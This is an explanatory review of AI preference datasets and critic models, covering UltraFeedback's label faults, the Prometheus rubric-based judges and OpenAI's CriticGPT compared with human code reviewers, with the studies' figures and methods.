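Developers mostly used UltraFeedback through UltraFeedback Binarized, a simplified version prepared for training by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. For each instruction, the answer with the highest overall score becomes the "chosen" one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the "rejected" one, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the dataset has about 61,100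 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and Hugging Face used it to train the chat model Zephyr-7B-β.

This format suits direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The format leaves out all the critiques, half of the answers, and the size of the score difference between the two remaining answers. If the four overall scores are 9, 8, 8 and 3, the pair may be 9 against 8 or 9 against 3, and the label is the same.

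*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that UltraFeedback's pairs gave the best overall training results of the preference datasets it tested. It also trained models on answers from only the strongest, middle-ranked or weakest models in the pool, and the results hardly differed. It concludes that GPT-4's choices between answers matter more than the quality of the answers. This helps explain why developers could discard the critiques and still be satisfied with the dataset.

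*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's critique prompt for evaluation, with GPT-4 judging the answers of newly trained models. GPT-4 still writes detailed advice to each model before giving a score, though an evaluation needs only the score.

### Argilla's correction

Argilla, a data-annotation company, found a fault in the overall scores while preparing to train its own model. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and read some of those at the top. Several were bad answers with the maximum score of 10, and the staff found that GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative.

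Argilla soon found hundreds of such cases and reported the fault to Cui and colleagues' project and to Hugging Face. It later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, less than 1 per cent of all the answers. But the binarized version uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one, so a bad answer with a false 10 would usually become an example for models to imitate. If each case concerned a different instruction, the fault could have affected about 3 per cent of the pairs.

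A reader cannot tell from a score of 10 alone that it is wrong. Without the critique, they would have to read the instruction and the answer and judge the answer afresh. With the critique, they can spot a mismatch within a few seconds, and a program could look for others by estimating a score from each critique and flagging large differences from the recorded score. This check finds only cases where the critique and the score disagree. If GPT-4 had overlooked an error, it would have written a favourable critique to go with the high score, and the check would miss the error.

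While work on the faulty scores continued, Argilla stopped using the overall scores and rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four aspect scores. The chosen answer changed in about half of the cases, compared with three quarters if both choices among the four answers had been random. The 2,000 faulty examples can account for only a small part of these changes, so GPT-4 must often have picked a different best answer when it scored aspects than when it wrote critiques. Some of the changes may come from ties for the top score, where the choice is arbitrary.

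This large change in the labels made little difference to the trained model's benchmark scores. Argilla trained Notus-7B with the same recipe as Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6 for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr. Many of the replaced choices were probably good enough to beat a random alternative. Both benchmarks also use GPT-4 as the judge, so they might not reveal errors that GPT-4 tends to make.

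Cui and colleagues used the critiques' overall scores for the version of UltraRM that did worse on WebGPT. If the false 10s were still in the data at that point, they are a third possible reason for its result, although errors in so few answers are unlikely to explain all of the 3.2 points.

### Audits of the binarized labels

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to check the labels in UltraFeedback and four other open preference datasets. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. People had supplied the scores for one of those three, HelpSteer, so the result does not show that GPT-4 is an unusually poor annotator. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which consists of code, where a missing feature or a syntax error often makes the worse answer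 easy to recognise.

A disagreement does not prove that the label is wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. But Djuhera and colleagues report that pairs in the wrong order harm training. They selected pairs from all five datasets by reward score, instruction quality and task type. A Llama model trained on these 190,000 pairs averaged 56.0 per cent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for UltraFeedback and 54.0 for the best single dataset, which was much larger than the selection. Since they used several criteria at once, the gain cannot be attributed to corrected labels alone.

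*Helpful or Safe* (2026) tests whether the binarized labels represent quality in general or favour some values over others. The study re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers. Two general-purpose reward models gave the chosen answer the higher score in 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of pairs. The 73.0 per cent result is the better evidence because that model's developers trained it without UltraFeedback. The third scorer, which rates safety, agreed with the labels in only 45.2 per cent of pairs, slightly but significantly below the 50 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.033).

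The study interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, which training then passes on as if it were general quality. That is plausible, since GPT-4 did not score safety as one of its four aspects. But the evidence for an active preference against safety is thin. An agreement rate of 45.2 per cent is 226 pairs out of 500, only 24 fewer than an even split. Cui and colleagues also chose not to add conversations about safety, so in many of the pairs both answers were probably harmless and the safety scorer had little basis for choosing between them. A stronger test would use only pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other is safer.

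The discarded critiques might help with those pairs. If GPT-4 gave a cautious answer a low score, its critique may show whether it objected to the caution or to a factual mistake, which a binary label does not record.

A correctly labeled pair can still be uninformative, because the rejected answer is picked at random and may be almost as good as the chosen one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps UltraFeedback's instructions but tests several ways to select new pairs of answers to compare.

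Many researchers still use the original labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on learning from unreliable preferences, trains on the binarized version without relabelling it. To simulate annotation errors, it swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 5 to 30 per cent of the pairs. It compares these datasets with one that has no added errors but still contains whatever mistakes GPT-4 made in 2023.

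## Prometheus: an open model trained to write critiques against a rubric

UltraCM, the critic model trained on UltraFeedback, judges every answer by the same general idea of quality, but a teacher may want to know specifically whether a ten-year-old could follow an answer. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained *Prometheus*, an open critic that reads the user's own criteria along with the answer. GPT-4 could already do this, but OpenAI disclosed little about the model, controlled when it changed and charged for each use. Kim and colleagues estimated that comparing several sizes of a model on 1,000 questions with GPT-4 cost over $2,000.

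### Four inputs and two outputs

Prometheus receives an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric names one criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The reference answer is an example that would earn a 5. Prometheus then writes a critique, which Kim and colleagues call feedback, followed by a score. An invented example shows the format:

| Part | Text |
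|---|---|
| Instruction | Write to my landlord. The boiler broke on Monday and I would like it repaired. |
| Response | The boiler is broken AGAIN. Sort it out. |
| Rubric: criterion | Is the message polite enough to keep a good relationship with the reader? |
| Rubric: scores | 1: insults the reader. 2: rude, but not insulting. 3: neutral, with no courtesy. 4: polite, with one abrupt phrase. 5: polite throughout. |
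| Reference answer | Hello Ms Hall, the boiler stopped working on Monday. Could you please send someone this week? Many thanks. |
| Output: feedback | The message gives an order where the reference answer makes a request, and the capital letters read as shouting. It has no greeting or thanks. It does not insult the landlord, so the overall score is 2. |
| Output: score | 2 |

The response also doesn't say that the boiler broke on Monday. A critique of its general quality might begin with that omission, but this rubric covers only politeness. Whether a critique is complete therefore depends on the rubric as well as the response.

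### Responses written to a fixed score

Kim and colleagues built a training set called the Feedback Collection in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics.
2. GPT-4 read four of them at a time, invented new ones and paraphrased them, until the set contained 1,000.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, each with a reference answer, for a total of 20,000.
4. GPT-4 wrote five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with feedback on each. This gave 100,000 responses.

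They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-Chat, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to produce the feedback and the score.

In the fourth step, GPT-4 received a score in the prompt, such as 2, and had to write a response that would earn that score and then explain why it would. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had instead read finished answers and judged how good they were.

Fixing the score in advance lets each score appear equally often, so the critic can't do well by giving nearly everything a 4. It probably also makes GPT-4 less likely to miss a flaw when writing the feedback, since it has just written that flaw into the response. GPT-4 had to give each response the same number of sentences as the reference answer, which keeps the critic from learning that longer responses are better.

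However, a response meant to earn a 2 may not deserve one. The feedback justifies a score that the researchers chose before the response was written, so Prometheus is trained on many plausible reasons for a score but no example of a critic who suspects a flaw, checks it and drops the objection. GPT-4 also introduced the flaws deliberately. In research on self-correction, models handled planted errors quite differently from their own natural ones, and the same may be true of critics.

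The published correlations suggest that Prometheus learned to recognize what GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that scores 2 or 4, which is a different skill from judging an answer. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. On new responses that GPT-4 had written to order under new rubrics, the scores from the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended scores. When GPT-4 scored the responses without being told the intended scores, its correlation was 0.743.

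Prometheus did much worse on answers from models that were simply trying to answer. Its scores correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.47 on each of three benchmarks, whereas GPT-4's repeated scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.95. Kim and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks' shorter instructions caused the drop. Another possible cause is the switch from deliberate flaws to natural ones.

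### The human tests

Nine crowdworkers, in three groups of three, carried out the human evaluation. Each group compared feedback from two critics from among Prometheus, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every worker read 45 responses, each with its own rubric, and none of the tasks involved mathematics or code. The workers scored each response, chose the better of two pieces of feedback on it and gave reasons for rejecting the other.

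Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.897 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 45 responses, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94. The test is therefore too small to distinguish Prometheus from GPT-4, though it does distinguish both from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.67 per cent of comparisons (58.62 per cent in the paper's results section) and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 79.57 per cent. Three people made at most 135 comparisons between Prometheus and GPT-4. Even if these were all independent, the result would be only about two standard errors from an even split.

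For each rejection, the workers could choose from six reasons: the feedback was too general, too critical, too optimistic, inconsistent with its score, irrelevant to the response or unrelated to the rubric. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Kim and colleagues think that training only on evaluation made Prometheus more likely to find fault.

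One published example shows why such preferences are a poor measure of accuracy. The question is which way a man is facing if, shortly after sunrise, he faces a pole whose shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. ChatGPT answered east. GPT-4 correctly gave south as the answer in its feedback and scored the response 3 out of 5, while Prometheus wrongly gave west and scored it 1. The workers still rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

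The exclusion of code probably helped Prometheus too. In another example, a program should count how often one word appears in a file but counts every word. GPT-4 found the bug, but Prometheus called the program correct and gave it a 5. Kim and colleagues also trained a critic from Code Llama, a model specialised in programming, and consider its score of 3 reasonable. But its feedback also said the program counted the word correctly, so the better score did not come from finding the bug.

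The comparison included no critiques written by people. The workers supplied scores and preferences, so the 58.67 per cent figure does not show whether Prometheus writes better feedback than a person would.

### What the rubric, reference answer and feedback contribute

Kim and colleagues trained three more versions of the smaller Prometheus, each without one part of the format. The first two columns of results show the correlation with the scores GPT-4 was told to aim for. The last column shows the correlation with the scores GPT-4 assigned to other models' answers on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions.

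| Training data | Rubrics seen in training | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowered Prometheus's performance the most. With a reference, the critic can compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself. This makes a small critic more useful, but someone still has to supply a good answer to every instruction. GPT-4 wrote the references for Vicuna Bench, so Prometheus was not fully independent of OpenAI.

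The rubric made little difference when Prometheus had seen it in training, presumably because the model could guess the criterion from the instruction. Rubrics it had not seen mattered more. Training on varied rubrics also helped. Another model, trained on only 12 broad rubrics from the FLASK benchmark, beat the larger Prometheus on FLASK (0.517 against 0.467) but did worse on Vicuna Bench (0.307 against 0.466).

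GPT-4 wrote most of the Feedback Collection's rubrics, and later work suggests this is a weakness. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges were less accurate with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that giving them more computation did not close the gap. Some later reward models use rubrics derived from human critiques.

The version without written feedback shows how well a critic scores responses when it doesn't write a critique first, which UltraFeedback didn't test. The loss was large on responses written to order (0.174 for new rubrics) but small on Vicuna Bench (0.044). Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, trained a classifier that assigns a score directly and tested it on Prometheus's test set. It reached 0.831 on new rubrics, against 0.815 for a similar model that generated its evaluation as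 text. Even the larger loss in the Prometheus experiment may therefore come partly from how the score-only version was trained, rather than from the missing critique.

### Prometheus 2

The first Prometheus could compare two responses only by scoring each separately, and the researchers had to score them again whenever they tied. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparison. The researchers paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which produced 200,000 pairs, and treated the response with the higher intended score as better. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback on what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

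Five annotators checked 200 of these comparisons and found that the feedback was consistent with the verdict in 99.5 per cent and fitted the criterion in 98.5 per cent. Consistency is a weak test because GPT-4 would probably write feedback that fits the stated winner whether or not that response was better.

Kim and colleagues trained one model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, both starting from the same base model. They then merged the two by averaging their parameters:

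merged parameter = α × (parameter of the scoring model) + (1 − α) × (parameter of the comparison model)

If α is 0.5 and a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, its merged value is 0.3. Prometheus 2 uses a variant that first discards a random part of what each model learned and enlarges the rest to compensate. The results for the larger version, based on Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, were:

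| Training | Scoring: average correlation with GPT-4 | Comparison: average agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparison only | – | 75.4% |
| Both in one training run | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Both separately, then merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training one model on both formats at once made it slightly worse at each than a specialist trained on that format alone, but merging the two specialists produced a model that beat both. Merging two models trained on the same format did not help, so the gain doesn't come simply from averaging any two models. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain why merging works.

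Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for a newer GPT-4. Prometheus 2 therefore closed about half the gap to GPT-4. The first Prometheus had reached 0.897 on a different test the previous year, but its correlation on FLASK's 2,000 answers was only half that, so the earlier figure may not indicate how well it does on other tests.

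In pairwise comparisons, training raised Mixtral's agreement with people from 77.4 to 85.5 per cent on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only from 71.4 to 72.0 per cent on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored 91.0 and 79.9 per cent on the two tests, respectively.

Prometheus 2 also depends heavily on reference answers. Without them, its correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while untrained Mixtral's fell only from 0.386 to 0.377. Most of the benefit of training therefore disappeared on that benchmark. On BiGGen Bench, Prometheus 2 kept a clearer lead without references, at 0.424 against Mixtral's 0.320.

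### Unfamiliar tasks

A critic that accepts custom criteria should be able to handle tasks its developers did not foresee. To check this, Huang and Qu's group tried Prometheus and three other fine-tuned judges on one another's tests and on several new ones. They used the larger Prometheus for the first three rows below and the smaller one for the rest.

| Task | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
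| Scoring responses on Prometheus's own test, new rubrics (correlation) | 0.869 | 0.743 |
| Choosing between two answers that people had compared | 29% | 76% |
| The same task, scoring each answer separately | 45% | 76% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer looks better | 17–33% | 64–77% |
| Detecting invented facts in three kinds of text | 45–51% | 72–85% |

Prometheus was not trained to choose between two answers, so the second row partly reflects its difficulty with that format. The result for misleading pairs is more worrying, because Prometheus scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which means it systematically preferred the polished wrong answer.

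In the last test, Huang and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask specifically about factual errors. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2.4 points compared with Prometheus's ordinary prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into single-task classifiers that could no longer follow new instructions. This slightly overstates the problem for Prometheus, since removing the rubric from its training considerably lowered its results on new rubrics. But its use of rubrics did not carry over to a task outside its usual format.

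Prometheus 2 had a similar problem in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which had judges evaluate plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. Judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, such as whether the tools were the right ones and in the right order, and a program computed the reference scores. Scores unrelated to the program's would match them about 50 per cent of the time. Six general models matched the reference scores 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the difficulty and on which model wrote the plans. Prometheus 2 matched them 57 to 69 per cent of the time, and its agreement with each of the other judges was close to chance (a kappa of 0.07 at most).

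Giving Prometheus 2 the correct sequence of tool calls, the equivalent of a reference answer, made it worse in all 15 combinations of plan-writing model and difficulty, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. It had learned to use well-written replies as references, and apparently could not use a list of tool calls in the same way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to specialised training, because Prometheus 2 was two years old, several of the other models were much larger, and it had not been trained on the three-level scale. But a user who downloads it for a new task faces the same conditions.

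GPT-4 wrote all the responses in the Feedback Collection in 2023, and their age is a separate problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers. On competition mathematics, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models was less accurate on answers from newer ones. Some of that drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, but retraining on the newer models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was part of the cause. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

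### Successors and current uses

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) adapted the recipe to other languages in *M-Prometheus*. They started from the newer Qwen2.5 models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write additional instructions and responses in five languages besides English, with the feedback in English. They also added 80,000 graded translations. The table compares the results with those of Prometheus 2 and of Qwen2.5 models not trained as judges.

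| Judge | RewardBench: general tasks in English | MM-Eval: up to 18 languages | Literary translation: rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 72.1% | 60.9% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 78.2% | 66.1% | 0.18 |
| M-Prometheus, 7B | 76.8% | 69.7% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.31 |
| M-Prometheus, 14B | 79.7% | 77.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 71.9% | 0.39 |

By 2025, an ordinary open model of the same size was a better general judge in English than Prometheus 2. M-Prometheus, which is Qwen2.5 with specialised training as a judge, did slightly worse than the original Qwen2.5 at general judging in English, but much better at judging text in other languages and literary translations. The larger M-Prometheus beat GPT-4o on literary translation. Its training data included graded translations, which gave it practice at a similar task.

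M-Prometheus was also good at choosing among answers. Pombal and colleagues had a small model write 30 answers to each question and let a judge pick the best. Answers picked by the 7-billion-parameter M-Prometheus would beat the small model's ordinary answers about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those picked by a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without M-Prometheus's training. All these tests measure verdicts, so they can't show whether the written feedback improved.

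*CompassJudger-2* (2025) trained judges with rewards for verifiably correct verdicts and reports that they beat the general Qwen2.5 models on some ordinary tasks. This is evidence that fine-tuning a model as a judge need not ruin its other abilities or make it a narrow classifier, though older judges are still open to that criticism.

Researchers still use the Prometheus format for comparison. *BoRP* (2026), which proposes a faster way to score conversations, rewrote its own criteria as five-level rubrics to compare its method with M-Prometheus. On one processor, the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus handled 6,200 conversations an hour and the 8-billion-parameter version of BoRP handled 57,800. M-Prometheus was slower partly because it writes a critique for every score.

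The original case for Prometheus was that users could run it themselves, keep its version fixed and avoid OpenAI's fees. Open general models now offer the same benefits. Two of the strongest judges in AgentJudgeBench, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, are open models with no specific training as judges. For an unfamiliar task, such a model with a carefully written rubric is the better starting point. A Prometheus-style critic is worth training when the task is narrow and stable, as translation is, and the developer has human judgements to test it against.

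## CriticGPT compared with paid human code reviewers

Kim and colleagues meant Prometheus to handle any criterion a user could write down. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT for a narrower task, finding bugs in short Python programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares its critiques with those of contractors paid to review the same code. Raters preferred the model's critiques, the reverse of OpenAI's 2022 result on summaries. As in 2022, OpenAI's aim was to help the people whose ratings it uses for RLHF.

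In one published example, the task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique quotes this line and points out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory. The flaw is serious because a file in /safedir_private would pass. The critique also faults the program for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the less important problems.

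### Training on inserted bugs

CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model, and OpenAI trained it much as it had trained ChatGPT. The main difference was an extra step at the start, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts subtle bugs and describes each one as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
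3. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and then trains the critic against it with reinforcement learning.

In the second step, contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it includes the inserted bug, whether it misses any other severe problem, and whether it contains a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. They also rate its concision and overall quality. Contractors are not told who wrote each critique, but they could presumably recognise their own descriptions, which they usually rated higher than independent raters did. For the final comparison with people, OpenAI made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

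To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, contractors had a model review the altered program three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find. OpenAI also updated the reviewing model twice, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

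The inserted bugs make the ratings more consistent. Suppose a contractor compares two critiques of a program without an inserted bug, one about how it handles empty input and the other about a library function. The contractor has to work out whether each claim is true, how much it matters and whether both critiques missed something worse. If the program has no serious bug, the choice may come down to style. When contractors know of a serious bug, they can check whether each critique mentions it, and they will usually agree.

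Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on nitpicks or completeness. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the program had an inserted bug than when it was an ordinary program with a low rating.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without the altered programs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, which the researchers attribute to a reward model trained on less consistent ratings. They used GPT-4 as the judge in this experiment because the results were too poor to justify a human evaluation.

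By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find as many inserted bugs.

### Searching for a fuller critique

Reinforcement learning also made the critic cautious, so it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic keep looking for problems and uses the reward model to choose among the resulting critiques.

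CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, each of which is a quoted passage of the program followed by a comment. The search starts by adding the symbols that open a quotation, so the critic has to select a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, and the reward model picks the best two critiques. The program then opens another quotation at the end of each, and the critic continues each one in four different ways. After four rounds, the number of candidates is

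n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

where n is the number of continuations, k the number of critiques kept after each round and d the number of rounds. The first round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight. The search returns the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one candidate critique has a reward-model score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a score of 1.4 and five highlights. With a length modifier of 0.1, the first critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the second scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. Developers can therefore adjust the balance between completeness and false claims without retraining the critic.

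McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique. More highlights made the critiques more complete but also added false claims and nitpicks. The researchers used four for most comparisons. Applying the same search to ChatGPT made its critiques more complete, but they still contained more spurious claims than CriticGPT's.

CriticGPT's developers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF. Finding out would have been too expensive, because they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set.

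### The comparison with people

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4 per cent of them.

OpenAI compared the critiques on programs with inserted bugs and on programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had noticed.

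| Comparison | Bugs | First critic preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | Inserted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | Natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |

Two of these figures are easy to confuse because both round to 63 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 63 per cent as CriticGPT's lead over people, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it as the lead over ChatGPT.

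McAleese and colleagues also express preferences as Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Solving for the difference in ratings gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A preference rate of 63 per cent corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(0.63/0.37), or about 92 points, and a rate of 80 per cent corresponds to about 241 points.

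CriticGPT's lead on natural bugs is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives a 69 per cent confidence interval of 60.5 to 65.1, or roughly 58 to 67 at 95 per cent. The results for CriticGPT alone and for a person using it are too close to tell which is better.

Each set of programs has its own bias. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the 80 per cent figure measures its performance on the kind of bug it had been trained to find. The set of natural bugs favours human reviewers, because it includes only mistakes that a person had already found. CriticGPT's true lead on natural errors of all kinds could be larger or smaller than 63 per cent suggests.

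Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, found many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why. The most important reason was that people made fewer comments. The second was that they did not always know the relevant Python libraries, and the third was that some bugs were hard to find. If the contractors had been asked for longer reviews, they might have found more bugs, but perhaps also made more false claims.

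McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors were a fair comparison for OpenAI's purpose, because CriticGPT was meant to improve their ratings. Their results are weaker evidence of how CriticGPT would compare with an engineer who has worked on the same program for years.

### False claims and human-model teams

The human critiques contained far fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had fewer of both than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still consider its rate "quite high". The raters were told to favour accurate and concise critiques, so their overall preference for CriticGPT already takes its false claims into account. But they had a description of the known bug. A developer without that description has to investigate every claim, so false ones waste more time.

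People can filter out some of those claims. In another experiment, OpenAI prefilled the contractors' review form with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Critiques written by teams of contractors and CriticGPT were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. Their rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks was between those of unaided people and CriticGPT alone. No setting of the length modifier in CriticGPT's search procedure gave the same combination of completeness and accuracy without the contractors. The contractors' help did not clearly make the critiques more popular with raters, who preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4 per cent of the time and CriticGPT's 62.8 per cent of the time.

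This kind of filter fails when the person believes the model's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured the problem in a fact-checking task. When raters saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the cases the model had got wrong. Showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite judgements seemed to reduce this effect, but it did not help them on the cases the model had got right, so they may have ignored both outputs.

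### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI also tried a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, most of which was not code. It selected answers that one annotator had called flawless. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor judged that the reported problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques in a separate replication, 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating.

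The result suggests that a critic trained on code can find errors in other tasks. Contractors reviewed only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the result doesn't show that people find four times as many errors with critiques. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, the 24 per cent of those in which contractors found errors would be 6 per cent of the total, the same share that unaided contractors found. The critiques would still have been useful, because contractors would have found as many errors while reviewing only a quarter of the answers.

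Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistaken, since the critique had told the contractor that something was wrong. OpenAI could reduce this risk by starting with the critiques its reward model scored highest, which were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated one.

### Short programs and untested benefits

The programs in these experiments were short. ChatGPT's answers in the training data averaged about 300 to 400 tokens. CriticGPT commented on one passage at a time and could not look at other files, but a bug in a large project can depend on several files at once.

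Because CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, it learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors had rarely inserted. It also performed better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. Prometheus had shown a similar weakness after training on deliberately flawed responses. McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to insert the bugs, because the model's bugs might be closer to ChatGPT's own mistakes.

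OpenAI did not test whether CriticGPT leads to a better ChatGPT, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Such a test would require two RLHF runs, one with critiques and one without, and then comparing the code the resulting models write. McAleese and colleagues assume that finding more bugs produces better labels and that better labels produce a better model. They also say this might fail because a critic can remove some human errors but introduce a consistent bias of its own, which training may then amplify.

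The CriticGPT study also tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two programs. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult problem like those in programming contests, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference.

This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions to such problems, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early model without the search procedure. Even so, the result is in line with OpenAI's 2022 experiment, which found no clear benefit on the same kind of choice.

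McAleese and colleagues also revisited the 2022 finding that a model could detect flaws in summaries that its critiques did not state. They trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54 per cent of the time. On code, critiques often revealed problems that a yes-or-no score missed. The result does not rule out that the critics detected flaws they did not state, because the classifier and the critic were separate models and each could have detected flaws the other missed.

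### The code reviewer that OpenAI deployed

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a different critic to review its own code. It had trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, to review pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the article describes as unsuitable for deployment because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run its code and tests. In OpenAI's evaluations, both abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

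The reviewer also has a different audience. OpenAI paid contractors to consider every comment that CriticGPT made, but a developer who gets too many false alarms can turn the reviewer off. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

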